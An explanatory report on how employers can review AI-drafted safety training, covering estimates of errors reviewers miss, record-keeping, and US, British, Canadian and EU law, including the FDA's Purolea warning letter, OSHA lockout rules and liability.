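With double review, an employer can estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any. Suppose two people separately review a new forklift course. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. Together they have found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6).

The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors in the course, then ten is half of the total, and the total is 20:

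12 × 10 / 6 = 20

About four errors therefore remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some, release them and count the marked fish in the next catch.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the reviewers had found five of the same errors instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, with seven still to find. If they had found eight of the same errors, the estimated total would be 15, with one still to find.

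The two annotators in Zhou's study found 329 errors between them, including 171 that both found. If each found about 250, the formula gives a total of about 365 errors, including roughly 36 that neither found.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally hard to find. Neither assumption is quite true, and shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the forklift course has 26 errors, and six are missing steps that neither reviewer would notice because both are designers who have never driven a forklift. These six errors don't affect the numbers in the formula, so the estimate is still 20, and the company expects four remaining errors when there are ten.

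Letting the second reviewer see the first one's comments has a similar effect, because it increases the overlap. If the reviewers divide the work instead, with one reading about brakes and the other about the law, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. The company should also remove false corrections before counting.

Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds reduces their shared blind spots, and deliberately planting errors in the draft can reveal some of those that remain. If neither reviewer notices any of the steps removed as a test, the estimate can't be trusted for real missing steps.

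A seeded test can replace one of the reviewers in the calculation. A reviewer who finds seven of ten seeded errors has probably found about 70% of the real ones too. If they found 14 real errors, that again suggests a total of 20. But the true catch rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the reviewer could have missed as few as one real error or as many as 26.

### A record that an outsider could check

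If an inspector asks two years later how the factory checked the air-pressure step, the approval log won't show them. The factory could keep a fuller record, whatever the law requires.

| What the factory keeps | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The unedited AI draft, the prompt and the name of the AI model | Which errors the reviewers faced |
| The source documents, in the versions the reviewers used | Whether they checked against the right manual |
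| Every change, with a name and a time | Who corrected what, and whether a later edit undid it |
| A reason and a page number for each critical statement, changed or not | Whether anyone checked the statements that needed no edit |
| Each objection and the evidence that settled it | Whether a reviewer could stop publication |
| The reviewers' qualifications and the time they had | Whether they could realistically have found the errors |

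Reviewers can easily leave out their reasons for accepting statements. An edit history shows only what the reviewer changed, and in the packaging-line module 191 of the 200 statements needed no change. Without a reason and a page number for each, the inspector can't tell which of those 191 the mechanic checked.

The unedited draft is also easy to lose. Stanley quotes an Axon executive telling prosecutors that the company didn't store original drafts, "by design", because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. In response to new legislation, Axon has since added an option to keep them. According to its 2026 guide, the option is off by default and saves the first version but not later edits. California's law on AI-drafted police reports, as described in a State Senate press release, requires departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and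 to identify who created the report and which recordings it relied on.

If the factory keeps the draft, it can later have another mechanic review it without seeing the first reviewer's changes, then compare the two sets of corrections. This produces a double-review estimate for a module that workers have already taken, using real errors instead of planted ones.

A reviewer can fake a detailed record too, for example by writing all 40 reasons on the afternoon after an accident. The software should therefore date each entry automatically and prevent later changes. The inspector can then look up three or four of the cited pages in the manual.

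## What does the law ask of an employer that approves AI-drafted training?

The clearest enforcement case so far involves Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug factory in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic products, including two labelled for shingles and genital herpes. During an inspection in October 2025, the firm told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. It had not checked them for accuracy. In its warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA treated the lack of review as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), a rule that predates generative AI by decades.

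That rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), requires a drug maker's quality control unit to approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The FDA did not forbid Purolea to use AI, but if the firm resumes production with AI's help, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces.

Inspectors also found that Purolea had never done process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes the intended product. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her. This is a missing-content error, like the air-pressure step missing from the packaging-line module, but the omission here was a legal duty. The FDA cited her reply as an example of overreliance on AI and did not accept it as an excuse.

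The case is only a rough guide for training departments, because the AI wrote procedures and records, not courses, and the plant had many other faults. Inspectors found insects and filth, and the firm sold its products without testing them for harmful microbes. *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech* (Nichols, 2026) argues that the firm's real failing was having no working quality unit to review the AI drafts. Nichols works for a company that sells quality-management software, but the letter supports the argument. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), likewise thinks the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to AI drafting.

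A warning letter is also an agency's opinion, not a court's, and this one carried no fine. Purolea's documents apparently got no real review, so the case doesn't settle what the FDA would do if someone signed documents without reading them. But the agency wants a review that makes sure the documents are accurate, and someone who hasn't read them can't do that.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel qualifications* requires drug makers to train employees in the operations they perform and in the written procedures that relate to their work. So if an AI drafts a cleaning procedure that leaves out a step and the quality unit approves it, the firm will train its workers to clean the equipment without that step. The FDA enforces the training rules, and *When Training Falls Short* lists companies the agency cited in 2025, including one with no procedure for training its inspectors.

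### What American safety law requires workers to learn

OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, doesn't appear to have a rule on who or what may draft a safety course. Its rules concern what the training covers and whether workers have learned it. Approval by several reviewers therefore wouldn't make an inadequate course lawful, though a factory could comply using a course nobody had reviewed if it happened to be right.

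OSHA's rule *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* covers the packaging line. Mechanics who lock out a machine must learn to recognise its energy sources, know the type and amount of energy, and know how to isolate and control it. After applying the locks, they must release or restrain any stored energy. Before starting work, they must verify that the machine is de-energised. The AI-drafted module omits releasing the air pressure, and its quiz key contradicts the rule on verification. Both errors could put the factory in breach. The British regulation and the invented citation would embarrass the factory in front of an inspector, but they probably aren't violations in themselves, because the lockout rule doesn't require a course to cite sources.

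The factory also needs a written lockout procedure for the machine. The rule exempts only machines that meet eight conditions. The first is that the machine has no stored energy that could endanger anyone, and this machine fails it because of the air in its cylinders.

An employer has to do more than give workers a procedure to read. One employee told OSHA that his company had handed out copies of its lockout procedures without ever discussing them. OSHA (2005) replied that this did not count as training, because each mechanic has to develop the skill to isolate the energy in every job he or she does. Under this reading, even a perfect AI-drafted procedure leaves most of the employer's duty unmet.

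The same problem limits online courses. OSHA (1994) told employers to be wary of relying solely on generic, packaged programmes, partly because some training has to cover the hazards of the particular site. OSHA (1999) accepted a telephone hotline for giving trainees access to a qualified trainer, provided they can reach the trainer during the course. OSHA (2019) stated that online training doesn't satisfy its requirements if it has no interactive and hands-on parts, or if workers can't get timely answers from a qualified trainer. These letters explain existing rules and can't add to them. They also predate the use of chatbots to answer trainees' questions. A chatbot probably wouldn't count as a qualified trainer, but OSHA doesn't seem to have ruled on this.

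Michaels (2010), in *OSHA Training Standards Policy Statement*, told inspectors that employers must also train workers in a language and vocabulary they can understand. A factory might use AI to translate an English module into Spanish and Vietnamese the same afternoon. If the safety manager reads only English, his or her approval covers only the English version, but the law applies to all three.

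### Records, and what an inspector can ask

The lockout rule requires very little paperwork on training. The employer must certify that it has trained its workers and kept the training up to date, but the certificate needs to list only each worker's name and the training dates. Workers generally don't have to sign anything, according to OSHA's 2019 letter. A learning management system produces this record automatically, so a factory can meet the record-keeping rule even if its training module leaves out the air pressure.

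But a complete file doesn't protect the employer if the training was inadequate. Michaels instructed inspectors to look beyond the paperwork, since workers may have a training record without having understood the training. An inspector can, for example, ask a mechanic how to release the air from the cylinders.

The lockout rule includes a form of independent review. At least once a year, a qualified employee who doesn't use a given procedure must inspect how others use it and go over their responsibilities with them. A good inspector would notice the missing step, though possibly not until workers had followed the module for months. Adding the step changes the procedure, and OSHA requires retraining for the people who work under it. At the invented factory, 400 workers took the module, so retraining could be expensive.

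Violations of these rules are common. OSHA recorded 2,177 violations of the lockout rule in fiscal year 2025, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's Top 10*. Of these, 675 concerned procedures, 422 concerned training and communication, and 345 concerned the periodic inspections. The totals don't show whether AI contributed to any of the violations.

The quality of a review can still matter when an employer contests a citation. OSHA normally has to show that the employer knew about the violation, or could have known with reasonable diligence. An employer whose mechanic checked every critical step against the manual has a better argument that it couldn't have known than one whose manager clicked "approve" after 40 seconds.

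Employers can also blame an accident on a worker's misconduct, but only if they had a suitable safety rule, communicated it adequately, looked for violations and enforced it. The faulty quiz key would badly damage this defence, because a mechanic who started a repair as soon as the lock was on would have been doing what the factory's own quiz had marked correct.

### Britain and Canada: did the employer do enough?

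In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to provide the information, instruction, training and supervision needed to keep employees safe, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 add that workers must get adequate training when they join and when they face new risks, such as a new machine. Regulations from 1998 on work equipment require training to cover the risks of using the equipment and the precautions to take. A packaging-line course that left out the dangers of compressed air would probably not meet that requirement.

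None of these laws mentions AI or requires anyone to sign a course. But in a British prosecution, the employer has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. A factory that gave its reviewer half an hour would find that hard to prove if the reviewer could have found the missing step by spending another hour at the machine.

Canadian law also considers the employer's care. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1978, a company charged with most regulatory offences can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence. WorkSafeNB, the New Brunswick regulator that published the list of faults in AI-written safety documents, referred to this standard when it told employers that "using AI does not replace your duty to exercise due diligence." According to Canadian HR Reporter's account of the advisory, employers may use AI for drafting but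 should always verify the draft before using it. They should also check that every legal reference is accurate, current and specific to New Brunswick.

The advisory restates existing law and doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Due diligence depends on the circumstances, so a court would expect more checking for a lockout procedure than for a note about tidy desks. Tobin, drawing on Canadian official guidance, describes the duty as identifying the hazards in the workplace and acting to prevent injuries. On that view, someone has to compare an AI draft with the workplace as well as with the regulations.

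New Brunswick employers have to keep training records for at least three years, according to WorkSafeNB's *Documentation, Record Keeping and Statistics*. A record of the review itself, with the reasons and page numbers described earlier, goes beyond this requirement, but an employer would need that kind of evidence to prove that it took care.

### Rules about who may write a course

California goes further with training on sexual harassment. Every two years, employers with at least five employees must train supervisors for two hours and other staff for one hour. The state's regulations require a trainer and an instructional designer to create any e-learning course together, and the designer must develop the content from material the trainer provides.

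The trainer must also be qualified. Employment lawyers qualify once they have been members of the bar for two years, and human-resources professionals need at least two years' practical experience in the field. Some university teachers with relevant experience also qualify. Anyone who takes the course must be able to ask a trainer questions and get an answer within two business days.

The regulations don't mention generative AI, so it isn't clear how they apply to an AI draft. If a qualified lawyer supplies the content and a designer uses AI to turn it into slides, the course probably complies. If a manager asks a chatbot for a harassment course and a lawyer approves it afterwards, the lawyer has reviewed material that an AI provided, which is the reverse of what the regulations describe. A careful enough lawyer might end up with the same course, but would have to add whatever the chatbot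 left out. The rule is useful because it brings in an expert before a finished draft can influence what the expert thinks of.

When a company's staff have paid bribes or committed fraud, the US Justice Department considers the company's compliance programme in deciding whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. The September 2024 version of its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells prosecutors to ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. On training, they ask whether the company tailored its training to the audience and the risks, how it measured effectiveness, and what it did about employees who failed the tests.

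A generic AI-written bribery course would do badly on these questions even if everything in it were true. A prosecutor might ask why salespeople who deal with foreign customs officials took the same course as warehouse staff. NAVEX's *AI can generate content. It can’t build your compliance program* warns that regulators won't accept "AI generated it" as a justification. NAVEX sells expert-written compliance courses, so the warning is also an advertisement, but it is consistent with the questions prosecutors ask. In NAVEX's own survey, 42% of respondents said their organisation already used AI in training programmes.

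### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight, but it mostly doesn't govern the review of AI-drafted courses.

Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A meaningful review of a training module requires much the same conditions.

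But the articles apply only to high-risk systems, and writing a course isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses in education and vocational training. The list has four entries, all of which involve judging people: deciding who gets into a course or institution, evaluating what people have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests.

The same software could therefore be high-risk for one task and not for another. An AI system that writes the lockout quiz is not on the list. If it also grades the answers and decides which mechanics must repeat the course, it may be, at least in a vocational college. It is less clear whether a factory's own training department counts as a vocational training institution. A separate part of the list covers employment, including AI that evaluates workers' performance or helps decide on promotions. According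 to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

Even for systems on the list, these duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. An employer's guide written before the summer of 2026 is likely to give the old date, and so is an AI draft that relies on it.

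The Act's rules on labelling AI content have applied since August 2026. Under Article 50(4), organisations must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to do so if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

A module that only the factory's workers can see probably doesn't inform "the public". A free safety course on a company's website might, since the draft guidelines included health and consumer protection in their definition of public interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*.

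For such a course, the quality of the review has legal consequences. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July include a section on the human-review exception. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the review must be substantive, not cursory. If an AI system makes a material change after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies. So a designer who has the safety manager's approval and then asks a chatbot to shorten the text may need a new review or a label. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may read the exception differently.

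The human-review exception covers only text. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* describes a separate duty to label deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for real people or events. If the factory clones the plant manager's voice to narrate the module, it may have to tell workers that the voice is AI-generated, even if someone checked the script carefully.

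The lack of a label also has no bearing on whether the course is correct. A company that put "generated by AI" on a lockout course with ten errors could comply with Article 50 but would still be in breach of its duty to train.

### What counts as "meaningful" human involvement

Data protection law has the most developed test of whether a person's involvement is real. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, such as refusing a loan, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can avoid the restriction by having a person take part in the decision, so regulators and courts had to work out when that person's involvement is real.

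European regulators' guidance from 2018 requires human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. Likewise, under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The hiring manager in the ICO's example, who clicks to reject every applicant with a low score, is not meaningfully involved.

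Courts have also examined companies' claims that a human was involved. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic and noted that Uber hadn't explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even though they formally decide on the loan.

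These rules protect people from decisions about them, so they don't apply to a lockout module itself, but they could apply to what the factory does with the quiz results. Suppose a European factory's software automatically suspends without pay any mechanic who fails the quiz. With the faulty key, it would suspend the mechanics who know that they have to test the machine. A supervisor who looked at the answers would soon find the error in the key, but confirming each suspension without looking at them would add no legal or practical protection.

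The test is a useful standard for a course review even where it has no legal force, but it mainly covers the reviewer's position and methods, and covers results much less. The doctors in Biro's experiment were competent, could see the patients' messages and could change anything in the drafts. They would probably have met the legal standard, yet they missed two-thirds of the faulty replies.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

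Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on algorithms that help officials make decisions, for example about bail or welfare benefits. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they don't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can buy a doubtful system and answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks each result. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

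The argument applies fairly well to WorkSafeNB's advice to "always review and verify". An employer that reads this advice may conclude that any AI tool is acceptable as long as somebody checks the drafts, and a vendor can defend a tool that invents regulations on the same grounds.

One reply is that having no duty to review may be worse. Purolea's owner might then have had a better excuse for not knowing the law, and an employer that wanted to save money would have one less reason to involve a mechanic. Review also works in some conditions, as in Zhou's study, where transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors from dictated notes. Green's examples also differ from training. A benefits algorithm may be unfair in ways that no official can correct one case at a time, whereas an employer can compare a lockout step with the machine.

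But this reply defends only reviews that work, and Green does not want to remove people from the process. He proposes requiring an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and approve the decision. Public approval would be excessive for a factory's training course, but requiring evidence makes sense there too. The factory could plant errors in a draft to test a mechanic's half-hour review before relying on it.

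Training laws already leave room for this, because compliance with most of them depends on whether workers are properly trained, not on whether somebody signed. Green's criticism applies most strongly to rules that accept the signature itself as the safeguard. The EU's human-review exception could become such a rule if regulators don't enforce the requirement for a substantive review.

### Who is liable when an approved module is wrong

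The employer is the first to be held responsible for the training in all of these countries. American safety law puts the duty to train on employers, and OSHA fines them, not the employee who approved the course. British courts have held since the 1930s that an employer keeps its duty to provide a safe system of work even if it delegates that duty to someone competent. Delegating the work to software probably doesn't remove the duty either.

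A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in a small consumer case. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement travel, and the airline later suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

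Separate rules govern compensation for an injured worker. In the United States, a mechanic hurt on the packaging line would usually get workers' compensation, which is insurance that pays without proof of fault. In exchange, the mechanic generally can't sue the employer for negligence, however poor the review was. Many states make an exception for deliberate harm, but carelessly approving the training would rarely qualify. In Britain, an injured worker can sue the employer for negligence, and the record of the review would be important evidence.

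Individuals can face charges in some places. British law allows the prosecution of directors and managers whose neglect contributed to an offence, and of employees who don't take reasonable care for others' safety. In Canada, anyone who directs other people's work has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent injury. A safety manager who approved a lockout module without reading it is at greater risk under these laws than a mechanic who had half an hour to review it and no power to delay publication. Neither kind of case seems to have reached court.

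The TRADESAFE survey suggests that workers see responsibility similarly. According to Tilo, respondents read about a faulty safety procedure that led to a serious injury. When AI had drafted the procedure and nobody had reviewed it, 56% blamed the company's leadership or its safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. When somebody had reviewed the AI draft, the share blaming leadership or the safety department fell to 39%. So a review may shift some blame away from the people in charge, even if it misses the error. Only 18% of respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for such errors.

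The employer would find it difficult to recover its losses from the company that made the AI system, because the contract usually limits the vendor's liability and tells the customer to check the output. An injured worker hasn't signed that contract, but courts have been reluctant to treat wrong information as a defective product. In 1991 an American appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to two people who relied on the book, picked and ate poisonous mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. In 2021 the EU's highest court reached a similar result about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

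Courts may treat AI software differently. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim that treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product to proceed, but only where it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case settled before trial. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble excludes information such as the content of e-books. An AI-written lockout module is information, but the system that wrote it is software, and it isn't clear which a court would consider defective.

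No court appears to have decided whether an employer met its duty to train by having someone approve an AI draft. If such a case arises, a judge would have to decide how much checking is reasonable when AI drafts are known to contain errors that reviewers miss. Employers will find it harder to argue that one quick read was enough as the evidence on missed errors improves.

An employer's own tests could also count against it. If the factory finds that its reviewers catch only 40% of planted errors and keeps publishing modules as before, an injured worker's lawyer could cite that figure. Some employers may decide it is safer not to measure. But a factory that measured the catch rate and then gave its reviewers more time could show a court what it had learned and changed, which is much closer to due diligence than a list of approvals.
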